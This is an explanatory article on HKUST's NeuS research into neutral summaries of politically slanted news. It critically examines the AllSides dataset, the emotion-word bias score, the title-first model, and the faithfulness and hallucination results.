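# NeuS: HKUST's work on neutral summaries of politically slanted news

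## Framing bias and the AllSides dataset

NeuS (Neutral Multi-News Summarization) is a research project on getting a computer to write a single neutral summary of an event from several politically slanted reports. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) defined this task, collected a dataset for it, proposed a score for slant and trained a model. The five authors, Nayeon Lee, Yejin Bang, Tiezheng Yu, Andrea Madotto and Pascale Fung, worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and presented the paper in July 2022 at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology. All but Yu had written a forerunner in 2021 as members of the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE), and the group's 2023 sequel lists the same affiliation.

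### Lexical and informational bias

NeuS targets a form of slant called framing bias. In 1993, the political communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting and emphasizing certain aspects of an event to promote one interpretation. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro wrote in 2006 that news outlets starting from the same facts can leave readers with radically different impressions through what they omit and which words they choose. A framed report may contain no false statements, in which case fact-checking will not catch it.

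The HKUST group took its categories, lexical and informational bias, from BASIL, a corpus of 300 news articles in which Fan, White and colleagues marked 1,727 slanted passages for *In Plain Sight* (2019). Lexical bias comes from word choice, such as "gunman" instead of "suspect". Informational bias comes from the choice of content, often a tangential or speculative detail that tilts the reader's view, and Fan and colleagues found it to be the more frequent kind. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) counts 1,623 sentences with either kind of bias among BASIL's 7,977, about one in five, which leaves a summarizer plenty of plain reporting to draw on. *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023) describes a similar distinction in social science. Equivalence framing presents the same information in different forms, much as lexical bias does, and emphasis framing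 highlights some aspects of an issue, much as informational bias does.

The NeuS paper illustrates framing bias with headlines about President Trump's hold on military aid to Ukraine. A left-leaning outlet wrote that he had ordered the hold "days before calling Ukrainian president". A right-leaning outlet wrote that the aid "was stalled over corruption concerns" and that the administration "decries media 'frenzy'". Lee and colleagues classify both details as informational bias because the corruption concerns are speculative and the media frenzy is tangential. They classify "stalled" as lexical bias because it sounds worse than "hold" but describes the same outcome.

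The other event is a shooting in Portland, after which police killed the man they suspected of it. The left-leaning headline refers to him as a "suspect" and to the person he allegedly shot as a "right-wing protester". The right-leaning headline uses "Antifa-supporting gunman" and "victim" instead.

These readings are plausible, but they depend on a prior judgement about which facts are central to the story and which are extra. Lee and colleagues do not flag that the left-leaning and centre headlines both pair the aid hold with the phone call, which also suggests a link. In the Portland case, the left-leaning and centre headlines lead with the suspect's death, while the right-leaning one leads with the police account that he appeared to target the man he shot. The paper's own heading for the event follows the right-leaning version.

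### Why a single summary

News aggregators such as Google News already show reports from different outlets side by side. Lee and colleagues object that readers must then be willing to compare the reports and able to pick out what is neutral in them. AllSides.com, an American site that rates outlets as left, centre or right, shows one report from each side along with a roundup, a short neutral summary written by its staff. Lee and colleagues see the time it takes to write roundups by hand as the bottleneck, and they propose to automate them.

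Under their task definition, a summary should keep the salient information in the articles and remove as much of their framing bias as possible. These goals conflict because a program can avoid slant by writing almost nothing, and the group's first attempt at a score had to deal with this problem.

### The 2021 forerunner

In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), Lee, Bang and colleagues had a program read a left and a right article and write a neutral one. They justified the task partly by arguing that showing people both sides may not be enough, citing a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. Because they had no neutral articles to train on, they used the centre outlet's report as the target. Their dataset, NeuWS, had 580 triplets (left, right and centre) for training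 and validation, collected through links on AllSides. They called the data "weakly-labeled" because no single correct neutral article exists and even the most neutral publisher has to judge what is important.

The researchers tested on 100 events from BASIL, where the slanted passages were already marked. BASIL draws on the Huffington Post, Fox News and the New York Times. The researchers considered the Times too liberal to represent the centre, so they replaced its articles with reports from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC.

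The score multiplies two quantities:

NEUTRAL = ROUGE-1 × (1 − BIAS)

Here, ROUGE-1 is the percentage of the centre article's words that reappear in the generated article. BIAS is the share of generated articles that still contain at least one of the marked passages. Most of the tested systems build on BART, a 2019 text-to-text neural network already trained on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning means training such a network further on examples of one task.

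| System | ROUGE-1 | BIAS | NEUTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART for one-sentence summaries (XSum), no fine-tuning on NeuWS | 7.79 | 6% | 7.32 |
| BART for news summaries (CNN/DailyMail), no fine-tuning on NeuWS | 16.93 | 30% | 11.85 |
| T5, a smaller network, fine-tuned on NeuWS | 18.72 | 38% | 11.61 |
| BART fine-tuned on NeuWS | 38.11 | 42% | 22.10 |
| BART fine-tuned on NeuWS and fake-news detection | 47.90 | 54% | 22.03 |
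| BART fine-tuned on NeuWS and propaganda detection | 46.86 | 23% | 36.08 |

The XSum system shows why the group multiplied the two scores. It kept a marked passage in only 6% of cases, but it wrote about one sentence per event and conveyed very little. The best system was also trained to recognize sentences that use a propaganda technique, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. Its score is 46.86 × 0.77 = 36.08. Choosing words by a controlled form of random sampling, instead of searching for the most likely text, raised this to 37.29. That gain is small, since with 100 test events each point of BIAS is a single article. The difference between training on propaganda detection and on fake-news detection is much larger, with marked passages kept in 23 articles and 54 respectively, so the kind of disinformation training matters.

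Human judges mostly agreed with the score. The group asked self-described centrist crowdworkers to compare outputs for 50 events, and the propaganda-trained system received 74% of the votes for being more neutral than plain fine-tuned BART.

Most of the bias that the systems removed was informational, while the share of purely lexical bias hardly changed. According to Lee and colleagues, a slanted addition is easier to detect because it tends to appear in only one of the two articles. In one left-leaning article, for example, Democrats want to see the report on Russian interference in the 2016 election "before President Donald Trump has a chance to interfere", a clause with no counterpart in the right-leaning article. A slanted word is harder to detect, they argue, because the rest of its sentence is neutral.

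That explanation is reasonable, but the measure may exaggerate the difference. BIAS counts a marked passage only if it is kept word for word. Informational passages tend to be longer, so light rewording can remove them from the count even when the insinuation remains.

BIAS also does not detect content that the system makes up. In one sample output, the best system changes Walmart to "Wal-MEX Inc.", and the score is unaffected. The score works only on hand-annotated articles, whereas the 2022 arousal score, which measures emotionally charged wording, needs only a reference summary.

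### What the 2022 dataset contains

For NeuS, the group made the centre report a third input and used AllSides' staff-written roundup in its place as the reference summary, the text that the model learns to imitate. Each entry in the AllSides dataset holds three reports with their headlines and a neutral summary with its own headline, along with the date, topic tags and names of the outlets. NeuS-Title, the model that writes a neutral title before the summary, uses the headlines. The most common tags are "Elections", "White House" and "Politics", followed by "Coronavirus" and "Immigration".

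One entry covers a House committee's 2019 request for documents from people around Trump. The left-leaning text lists 81 recipients and mentions possible obstruction of justice. The centre text mentions Trump's business dealings and communications with Vladimir Putin. The right-leaning text opens with "Democrats are desperate to take down President Donald Trump" and calls the earlier Russia investigation a waste of money. The AllSides summary includes the 81 recipients and possible obstruction from the left-leaning text, along with the business dealings and Russia from the centre text. It uses none of the right-leaning text's judgments. A model that imitates this summary has to learn which statements are reporting, rather than average the three positions. On some events, nearly all of those statements will come from one or two of the three sources.

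The three reports in that entry total six sentences. Lee and colleagues also released full-length articles, but only for a smaller subset, which they did not use in the paper. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias*, followed the links to recover the full texts, but many links had gone dead, so they got complete triplets for only 1,766 events. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, built a new dataset from whole articles partly because earlier ones, NeuS among those they cite, use abstracts or lack political labels for each article. The complaint about abstracts applies to NeuS, but the one about labels hardly does, since every text is labelled with its outlet's leaning. The data mostly lacks slant that builds up over a long article, through the order of quotations or a fact that the reporter buries near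 the end.

The dataset also leaves out bias in which topics outlets choose to cover or ignore. Wang, Dörr and colleagues, who built a tool that annotates hundreds of news articles a day, distinguish this choice from the framing of an issue. Lee and colleagues discarded every event for which AllSides did not offer all three reports, so a story that one side ignored never reaches the model.

### How many triplets

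Lee and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the size of the dataset. They report 3,564 triplets, or 10,692 articles, but then assign two thirds, "which is 2,276", to training and validation and the remaining 1,188 to testing, which adds up to 3,464. The 2,276 is probably a typo for 2,376, since two thirds of 3,564 is 2,376 and one third is 1,188.

Later papers report a lower figure that a typing error cannot explain. *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss* (Bang, Lee and Fung, 2023), the sequel that trains a model to turn left-leaning reports into right-leaning ones and back, gives 3,066 triplets for the same dataset. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) used the released split and reports 2,452 triplets for training, 307 for validation and 307 for testing, also a total of 3,066. The repository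 holds a raw crawl of AllSides up to 19 October 2021, a filtered version and the final files, but its description gives no count. Filtering between the crawl and the release would explain the missing 498 triplets, though the group does not say so. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two other figures, 3,464 triplets in its text and 3,951 in its table.

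A few hundred triplets more or less make little difference in training, but scores on a test set of 1,188 events aren't directly comparable with scores on one of 307. LexRank, an older program that copies out representative sentences, has an arousal score of 4.76 in the 2022 paper and 3.95 in Lei and Huang's. Yet the score Lei and Huang list for the NeuS model is identical to the 2022 figure, so their comparison may well mix results from two test sets. This matters somewhat because, as of 2025, they knew of no other dataset for the task.

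### Whose neutrality

AllSides both sorts the outlets and supplies the neutral text, so the meaning of "neutral" in NeuS depends heavily on one organization. In 2021, Lee and colleagues described its rating method as a mix of editorial reviews, blind surveys with more than 10,000 participants, independent reviews and third-party research. The ratings apply to publishers, and each article takes its publisher's rating. Lee and colleagues cite AllSides' own explanation that a center rating does not guarantee an absence of bias, and add that editorial judgment brings human bias into any newsroom. Bang and colleagues even treat center articles as biased inputs.

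The argument against trusting centre outlets also applies to the people who write the roundups, since they too judge what to include. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this in their ethics section, where they say that they aim for a comprehensive summary of several sides "instead of trying to generate a gold standard 'neutral' article". In practice, though, they treat the AllSides summary as the gold standard, because they train the model to reproduce it and compute the scores for both slant and retained information by comparing the model's output with it. Liu and colleagues, writing in 2025, drop the caveat and call that summary "a bias-free target".

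The limited evidence available supports a narrower claim. Liu and colleagues used a language model to pick out words that express an attitude, then added up their emotional intensity using a dictionary. The AllSides summaries scored 1.48 against 2.44 for the source articles, so the staff do write in calmer language, but this settles only the lexical half of the question.

Bang and colleagues reproduce an AllSides entry on Trump's visit to a church in June 2020. The left-leaning and centre headlines both report that officers used tear gas on protesters before the visit. The right-leaning headline describes Trump paying homage to a church "burned in riots". AllSides' neutral title, "Controversy Surrounds Trump Church Visit, Dispersal of Protesters", contains no charged claim from either side, but it also omits the tear gas. By Bang and colleagues' own definition, leaving out a fact that two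 of three outlets put in the headline is a choice about information, and a model trained on such titles will learn to leave out similar facts.

Having more than one reference per event would at least show where careful writers disagree. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Semantic Overlap Summarization Task* (2024) uses another AllSides collection, covering 2,925 events, for the related task of summarizing what a left and a right article have in common. For each of the 137 events in its test set, it pairs the AllSides text with three summaries by human annotators. NeuS has only one reference per event, so a summary that differs from it in a defensible way loses points.

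The dataset is also limited to English-language sources, most of them American, and its "left" and "right" labels refer to domestic American politics. Lee and colleagues hoped to try the method on other languages and cultures, but that would require news that someone has already sorted by political leaning and summarized by hand.

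## Scoring bias by emotionally charged words

For NeuS, Lee and colleagues replaced the hand-marked passages used in 2021 with a count of emotionally charged words. They reasoned that lexical and informational bias both tend to push readers towards a positive or negative view of someone, and that the words used reflect this.

### The word list

The score uses a dictionary of emotional associations that Mohammad compiled at the National Research Council Canada and described in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (2018). The dictionary has ratings from 0 to 1 for 20,007 English words on valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (weak to powerful). "Love" has a valence of 1.000 and "toxic" 0.008, while "homicide" has an arousal of 0.973 and "siesta" 0.046. NeuS uses only valence and arousal.

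People use numerical rating scales unevenly, so Mohammad asked raters to compare words instead. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the ones with the most and the least of a quality. If a rater picks A as the highest and D as the lowest from A, B, C and D, we know the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. Each word appeared in eight such sets, and at least six people judged each set. A word's score is the share of judgments that put it highest minus the share that put it lowest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a word that raters put highest half the time and never lowest scores 0.5 before rescaling and 0.75 after.

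To test reliability, Mohammad repeatedly split the responses into random halves and scored the words from each half. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. Correlations with an older list, published by Warriner and colleagues in 2013, were lower, at 0.81 for valence and 0.62 for arousal. Noise in the older list probably explains part of the gap, since scores from halves of its responses correlated at only 0.69 for arousal. Still, the two lists rank words quite differently on arousal, which is the quantity NeuS adds up.

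Lee and colleagues used a word list rather than a neural classifier to judge how positive or negative a summary is, because they wanted readers to see which words produced a score, which a classifier doesn't show. They also wanted to distinguish near-synonyms such as "dead" and "murdered", which have separate values in the list.

### From words to a score

Negative words alone do not indicate slant. A fair report headed "Terror Attack in Pakistan" will be full of them, and "riot" may simply be the right word for what happened. Lee and colleagues therefore measure polarity relative to the reference summary, in four steps:

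1. Remove every word of the generated summary that also appears in the reference summary.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35.
3. Add up the arousal values of the positive words and of the negative words separately, then add the two totals.
4. Average the results over all events in the test set.

An AllSides entry on Texas's 2021 abortion law shows the effect of each step. *NeutraSum* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entry and gives values for some of its words. The team reissued that paper in October 2025 as *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, the study that compared AllSides summaries with their sources. The table adds two words that do not come from the Texas articles: "stalled", from an entry on President Biden's spending bills, and "inadequate", the team's paraphrase of a phrase in a generated summary.

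| Word | Valence | Arousal | Adds to the score, if absent from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| controversial | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| blow | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| sue | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| inadequate | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| allows | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| curb | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0 |
| stalled | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0 |

The left-leaning article calls the law "controversial" and the court ruling that kept it in force "a blow to abortion rights advocates". If a generated summary repeated "controversial" (0.89) and "blow" (0.75), they would add 1.64 to its score. But the AllSides summary also contains "controversial", so the first step removes that word and only 0.75 remains.

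"Stalled" adds nothing to the score because its valence is just inside the neutral band, yet it is Lee and colleagues' own example of lexical bias. Loosening the cut-off to include it would hardly help, since the word would then add only 0.25. The score weights words by how exciting they are, and much disparaging language is calm. For example, "inadequate" is far more negative than "controversial" but counts for about half as much.

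The cut-offs also tie the score to one edition of the list, the August 2018 release used in Lee and colleagues' code. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) expanded the list to about 55,000 entries and changed the scale to run from −1 to 1, where the equivalent cut-offs are −0.30 and 0.30. Anyone who uses the new list without converting its scores to the old scale will count neutral words as negative and subtract points for calm ones.

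### The human check

To see whether the arousal score matches human judgment, Lee and colleagues showed annotators 50 pairs of generated summaries. Both summaries in a pair covered the same event, but one had a higher score. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided which summary was more biased "toward one side or the other side in the reporting of news". The annotators were research students from countries including Canada, China, Iran and Poland. Lee and colleagues excluded Americans to keep party loyalty out of the answers, and all the annotators said they had no leaning in US politics.

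The majority picked the higher-scoring summary in 80% of the pairs, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets of choices was 0.636. The correlation adds little to the percentage because, with only two options per pair, the rate of agreement largely determines it. If the choices split evenly, 80% agreement gives a correlation of 0.60.

With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from roughly 67% to 89%. Even the lower end is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the score tracks something that people perceive as bias, though it is much less certain how closely.

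The check also doesn't show whether readers notice small differences, because Lee and colleagues do not report how far apart the scores in each pair were. This matters because the difference in their main result is small. The title-first model scores 2.53 and plain fine-tuning 2.85, a gap of 0.32, which is less than half the value of the single word "blow".

Choosing outsiders with no stake in American politics also had a drawback, because they may miss its coded vocabulary, such as the competing names each side gives to a law. The annotators had also just read the paper's definition of framing bias and its sample headlines, so some of the agreement may come from learning what the researchers were looking for.

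### What the score misses

The score is a sum, so longer summaries tend to score higher. For a story about a House committee's request for Trump's tax returns, Pegasus, a summarization network trained on a different news dataset, wrote about 190 words, while BART fine-tuned on the AllSides data wrote 19. Across the test set, Pegasus averages 7.51 and the fine-tuned model 2.85. Lee and colleagues suggest that invented political content causes such high scores, and their examples do contain some, but length must explain part of the gap. If those lengths were typical, Pegasus would have the lower score per word. Lee and colleagues could easily have corrected for length by dividing by the number of words, or at least reported the per-word score in a second column.

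The bias score does not penalize a summary for leaving out an inconvenient fact, and an empty summary gets zero, the best possible score. To cover this risk, Lee and colleagues separately score word overlap with the reference. Unlike in 2021, they do not multiply slant and content into one number, so readers have to decide how much lost content to accept for a calmer summary.

The arousal score also does not detect factual errors unless they involve charged words. In one of the paper's showcase examples, the title-first model attributes a request for documents to the House intelligence committee, but the source names the Judiciary Committee. The paper checks for such errors with another automatic measure, which tests whether the summary and the sources give the same answers to questions.

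The score also doesn't show which side a summary favours. The separate totals for positive and negative words don't show this either, because a text can favour Democrats or Republicans by praising one party or attacking the other.

Relying on a single reference causes a subtler problem, because the score depends on which facts that reference includes. The words "sue" and "allows" describe the Texas law's provision letting private citizens sue people who help with an abortion. The AllSides summary mentions this provision, so both words are exempt. If the AllSides summary had left it out, a generated summary that accurately reported the provision would have gained 1.16 points of "bias".

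The opposite error also occurs. The AllSides summary uses "controversial" only to describe how left-leaning and centre outlets framed the law. The score matches words regardless of who is speaking, so a generated summary could call the law controversial in its own voice without penalty.

Lee and colleagues suggest a variant that needs no reference. It removes the words that appear in the source articles and scores the rest. They propose it for detecting hallucination, which is content that the sources do not support. It suits this purpose because the model must have added any remaining charged words. It would fail as a measure of slant because it ignores every word the model copies. LexRank, which only copies sentences, would always score zero, however partisan those sentences were.

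The best argument for the score is still its interpretability. These faults are visible because anyone can trace a total back to particular words, which is much harder with a neural classifier. Mohammad's guidance for the list recommends comparing scores rather than reading them alone, and using large amounts of text. Comparing two models' averages over more than a thousand summaries fits that advice, but scoring a single summary does not. He writes, "Do not draw inferences about a single sentence or utterance" from the values of its words. Raters judged each word in its most common sense and without context, and the resulting errors average out only over large amounts of text.

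### NeutraSum

The October version of NeutraSum tests the premise behind the score by applying the word list to the AllSides articles. Mean arousal was 7.52 for left-leaning articles, 7.29 for centre and 7.42 for right-leaning. Liu and colleagues describe the differences between the three groups' emotional profiles, which combine valence, arousal and dominance, as statistically significant.

The differences in arousal are tiny, whether or not they are statistically significant. The largest is 0.23, about 3%, which is less than a third of the score for the single word "blow". With more than 3,000 articles on each side, a statistical test can detect differences that no reader would notice. No word scores above 1, so the means are presumably totals per article, and article length may also contribute to the differences. Centre articles are the calmest, which fits the premise. But if slanted articles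 are barely more charged than centre ones, a drop in arousal is weak evidence that a summary has lost its partisan slant.

The team's alternative score counts only the attitude words that a language model picks out by reasoning step by step. By this score, the AllSides summaries were calmer than their sources. In principle, the method accounts for context, since a model can recognize that "sue" in a description of a law expresses no opinion. It also removes the need for a reference. But the choice of words depends on a model that may have political leanings or give different answers on different runs. Luo and colleagues concede this and defend the score as a way to see which words carry the tone, rather than as a definitive measurement. Calm disparagement would presumably still count for little, because the intensity values come from the same list.

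Like the HKUST models, NeutraSum is a summarization model made by fine-tuning BART to reproduce the AllSides summary. Its training adds two losses, which are penalties the model learns to reduce. Both losses use a second collection of left- and right-leaning articles and work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a text.

The equal-distance loss is the gap between two similarities:

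loss = | sim(h, left) − sim(h, right) |

Here *h* is the embedding of the three input articles, and "left" and "right" are average embeddings of articles from the second collection. If *h* has a similarity of 0.6 to the left-leaning articles and 0.4 to the right-leaning ones, the loss is 0.2. The contrastive loss pulls *h* towards the embedding of the AllSides summary and pushes it away from the partisan articles. In the final model, these two losses and the ordinary summarization loss have equal weight.

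Equal distance is a questionable definition of neutrality, because an AllSides summary that draws mostly on one or two of the reports need not fall halfway between left and right. The partisan articles in the second collection also cover other events, so a difference in similarity may reflect topic as much as politics. *h* represents the input, so the losses affect the summary's wording only indirectly. Neither loss uses the word list, although the October abstract describes the model as explicitly targeting emotional language.

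The evidence that the losses work is thin. In January, Luo and colleagues measured bias with the political compass test, a questionnaire that scores respondents on an economic and a social axis, with zero as the centre. NeutraSum and the title-first NeuS model both scored −0.38 on the economic axis, but NeutraSum was closer to the centre on the social axis, at 2.41 against 3.13. This result was unstable, because the social score became negative, between −2.5 and −4.0, with each of the four other loss weightings they tried. The test also measures how a model answers general political questions, and the team acknowledges that it can't assess attitudes to a specific event. In the October version, they reported that NeutraSum had a lower emotional bias score than the other models. But they still state in an appendix to that version that "there is no clear relation between sentiment and political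 polarity", which undermines a bias score based on emotional words.

NeutraSum's summaries contain about 53% of the words in the reference, compared with 36% for the title-first model. But Luo and colleagues set the output length at 100 to 250, and longer texts contain more of the reference's words almost automatically. The models score about the same on BLEU, which measures how much of the generated text appears in the reference, at 11.99 and 12.05.

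For the Texas entry, NeutraSum wrote that the court would allow "Texas's heartbeat abortion law" to stand, copying the phrase from the right-leaning article. The AllSides summary identifies "heartbeat abortion law" as the name right-leaning outlets often used, and because the summary quotes the phrase, the 2022 arousal score would exempt every word of it. NeutraSum's summary ends with the claim that opponents of the law "say it does not go far enough". None of the three source texts contains this claim, and it reverses the opponents' position, since people who oppose an abortion ban generally think it goes too far. Luo and colleagues present the sentence as a neutral account of both sides.

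## Writing a neutral title first

The 2022 model NeuS-Title writes a neutral headline before the summary. The closest model for comparison is NeuSFT, the same BART network fine-tuned on the AllSides articles without their headlines.

### Headlines as condensed framing

The design is based on the group's case study of AllSides entries. Lee and colleagues found that a headline usually has the same framing as the text below it, which makes sense because the headline sums up the text. They allow an exception for non-mainstream outlets that use clickbait.

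In one of the paper's examples, President Trump called the "fake news media" the true enemy of the people. The left-leaning headline adds that he did so "even as CNN receives another suspected bomb", which hints that his words put journalists in danger. The right-leaning headline blames "fake news" for anger in the country and mentions "biased reports". Readers can tell from either headline alone who is supposed to be at fault.

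The observation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often it holds. Their table of examples contains only headlines, so it can't show whether the articles match. They do print the texts for the entry on the House committee's document requests, but the match is clear only for the right-leaning article. Its headline calls the requests an "assault" on the Trump administration, and its text is just as hostile. The left-leaning headline announces a list of the 81 people and entities under investigation, and only the text mentions corruption and abuses of power.

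### How the title steers the summary

Lee and colleagues reasoned that a headline would be easier to neutralize than a whole article, and that the neutral headline could then guide the rest. They combined both steps into a single sequence of text, so they didn't have to add any parts to BART.

Each report in the input consists of the marker "TITLE=>" and its headline, then the marker "ARTICLE=>" and its text. A separator divides the reports. The model learns to produce output in the same form, with the AllSides title after the first marker and the AllSides summary after the second.

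BART writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the input and on everything written so far. The probability of an output is therefore a product:

p(title, summary | reports) = p(title | reports) × p(summary | title, reports)

The title influences the summary through the second factor. Once the model has written "House Committee Seeks Trump Tax Returns", it is more likely to continue with a sentence about the request and less likely to bring up the Democrats' motives. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the whole product, so one ordinary loss is enough for both the title and the summary.

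A bad title also steers the summary. In training, the model only sees summaries that follow titles written by AllSides staff, but in use it writes the title itself, and it hasn't been trained to recover from a poor one.

The researchers shuffled the left, centre and right reports at random for each event. With a fixed order, the model might have learned a shortcut, such as copying from the centre report's usual position. The markers do not give the outlet's political leaning either, so the model can rely only on the wording.

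Besides writing the title first, NeuS-Title differs from NeuSFT in that it receives the three source headlines and learns from the AllSides title, so any improvement could come from this extra material rather than the order of writing. The paper does not test a version that reads the headlines but writes only a summary, or one that writes the title last, either of which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

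Both models start from BART-large, which has 406 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Training ran for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, with 16 examples per batch and a learning rate of 0.00003, and took less than six hours on a single graphics card. Lee and colleagues did not tune these settings and ran the experiment only once. Scores usually vary slightly between runs, so it is hard to know how much of a small difference is due to chance.

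### Scores against other summarizers

The paper also tests four summarizers that were not trained on AllSides data. LexRank copies representative sentences. BART-CNN was trained on individual CNN and Daily Mail articles paired with short highlights. BART-Multi and Pegasus-Multi were trained to summarize multiple documents using *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 56,216 roundups by editors at the site Newser, together with the articles they cite.

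| System | Arousal (lower is better) | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | FeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three source texts | 10.40 | 8.27 | 56.57% | – | – |
| LexRank | 4.76 | 12.21 | 39.08% | 33.60% | 53.44% |
| BART-CNN | 3.32 | 10.49 | 35.63% | 33.76% | 58.03% |
| Pegasus-Multi | 7.51 | 6.12 | 44.42% | 30.03% | 22.24% |
| BART-Multi | 8.61 | 4.24 | 35.76% | 23.01% | 21.06% |
| NeuSFT | 2.85 | 11.67 | 35.11% | 36.76% | 58.50% |
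| NeuS-Title | 2.53 | 12.05 | 36.07% | 35.49% | 45.95% |

F1 combines recall (how much of the reference appears in the generated summary) and precision (how much of the generated summary appears in the reference). FeQA measures the summary's faithfulness to the source articles.

The training data affects the arousal score far more than the titles do. BART scores 8.61 after training on Multi-News and 2.85 after training on AllSides. Bang and colleagues later fine-tuned Pegasus on AllSides, and it scored 3.30 instead of 7.51. Adding titles to BART lowers the score by only another 0.32. When Liu and colleagues counted only words that express an attitude, that difference almost vanished, with NeuSFT at 1.82 and NeuS-Title at 1.81.

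However, BART-CNN scores 3.32 without training on any AllSides summaries, so fine-tuning on them improves the score by only 0.47. It seems that any model that writes short news summaries could achieve much of the drop from the sources' 10.40.

Lee and colleagues describe NeuS-Title as slightly better on every measure except FeQA. That is true of their main table, but their appendix shows F1 falling from 36.76% to 35.49%, and from 16.27% to 15.69% for two-word sequences. NeuS-Title therefore covers a little more of the reference but also adds more words that are not in it. Bang and colleagues used BERTScore to compare the outputs with the reference by meaning rather than exact wording. NeuSFT scored 70.10% and NeuS-Title 70.50%, so the two models are practically level on retained content.

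LexRank can drop slanted sentences but cannot reword them. It has the second-highest recall of the six systems, but its arousal score is much higher than NeuSFT's. The researchers conclude that a summary can be good by the usual standard without being neutral.

### The fall in faithfulness

The largest effect of adding titles is a fall in FeQA of more than 12 points. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, designed this score to detect statements in a summary that its source does not support. It works in three steps:

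1. Hide a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and have one network turn the sentence into a question that the hidden phrase answers.
2. Have a second network answer the question from the source.
3. Measure the word overlap between the two answers, and average over all questions.

For example, one summary said that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match, but the source named Ross Wallace and Reid. The question "Who could return with Reid?" gets the answer Marney from the summary but Wallace from the source, so the summary loses points.

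Lee and colleagues chose FeQA partly for its "high correlation" with human judgments of faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues found a higher correlation for FeQA than for the other measures they tested, but it was only 0.32 on one news dataset and 0.26 on another with more rewording. The score can also penalize a correct answer for being worded differently, such as "Donald Trump" where the other text has his full title. In a check of 100 questions, the answering network behaved correctly on 78.

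This weakness probably hurts NeuS-Title more than NeuSFT. According to Lee and colleagues, NeuSFT often copies a source sentence unchanged, while NeuS-Title paraphrases more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained four versions of BART to write headlines, each on examples with a different amount of copying. The version that copied least took 50% of its output words from the source, and 72% of the human ratings of its output were "faithful". For the version that copied most, these figures were 87% and 89%.

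Ladhak and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems that copy about the same amount. The NeuS paper does not report how much each model copies, so the fall in FeQA may partly reflect harmless rewording. But people, not software, gave the ratings in the headline experiment, so rewording also brings real errors. NeuS-Title's sample outputs contain some errors, such as "Stondland" for the ambassador Gordon Sondland, although NeuSFT also misspells the name, as "Sonderland".

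### Invented political content

Pegasus-Multi and BART-Multi have by far the lowest FeQA scores and the highest arousal scores. This surprised Lee and colleagues, because these models had learned to combine several articles. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had invented political content, a danger they say earlier work on hallucination had overlooked.

In one source text, President Trump attacked what he called a "phony" BuzzFeed story and the coverage of it. A multi-document model changed the day of the attack from Saturday to Sunday and wrote that he called the outlet "dishonest" and "fake news". It also made up a tweet in which he complained that the media "is working overtime to make this story look like it is true". Lee and colleagues treat the added labels as slanted style and the elaboration of his complaint as informational bias.

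In another case, the sources describe a tense phone call between a reporter and Kellyanne Conway, a White House counselor. In the generated text, the White House threatens to get the reporter fired, with a made-up quotation, and the counselor is named "katie holmes". The researchers suspect that such passages come from text the models memorized in training, but they did not trace any to its origin.

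An invented quotation in a summary presented as neutral is arguably worse than a slanted source, because readers have no reason to suspect it. It is less certain whether invention explains the high arousal scores. Fabbri and colleagues report that summaries in Multi-News average 264 words, compared with 56 in the CNN and Daily Mail data. The source articles for each Multi-News summary total about 2,100 words on average, while the three texts on the document requests total about 135, so a model that has learned to write at Newser's length must repeat itself or add material.

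The high recall and low F1 of Pegasus-Multi also point to long outputs. F1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the summary and the reference, so the two scores give a rough estimate of length:

length of summary ÷ length of reference = 2 × recall ÷ F1 − 1

Subtracting recall leaves the words that do not match the reference, which are roughly the ones that can add to the arousal score.

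| System | Length, relative to reference | Unmatched words, relative to reference length | Arousal per unit of unmatched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus-Multi | 1.96 | 1.51 | 5.0 |
| BART-Multi | 2.11 | 1.75 | 4.9 |
| NeuSFT | 0.91 | 0.56 | 5.1 |
| NeuS-Title | 1.03 | 0.67 | 3.8 |

These are estimates from averages, so small differences mean little. The multi-document models seem to add words about as charged as those NeuSFT adds, but roughly three times as many. Liu and colleagues' count of attitude words fits this reading, since Pegasus-Multi scores 1.75, slightly below both NeuS models. The multi-document models do invent content, but the arousal scores do not show that this content is more inflammatory than ordinary news copy.

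NeuS-Title does better by the same estimate. It adds more unmatched words than NeuSFT but still has a lower total, so its wording does seem calmer. This is better evidence for the title-first design than the raw difference of 0.32.

### The 81 document requests

Calmer wording can hide other faults, as in the entry on the House committee's document requests. NeuSFT's entire summary is one sentence copied from the right-leaning report. It calls the earlier Russia probe ineffective and "a waste of time and taxpayer money", and it does not mention the requests. The summary would probably score highly on FeQA, because every word of it is in a source.

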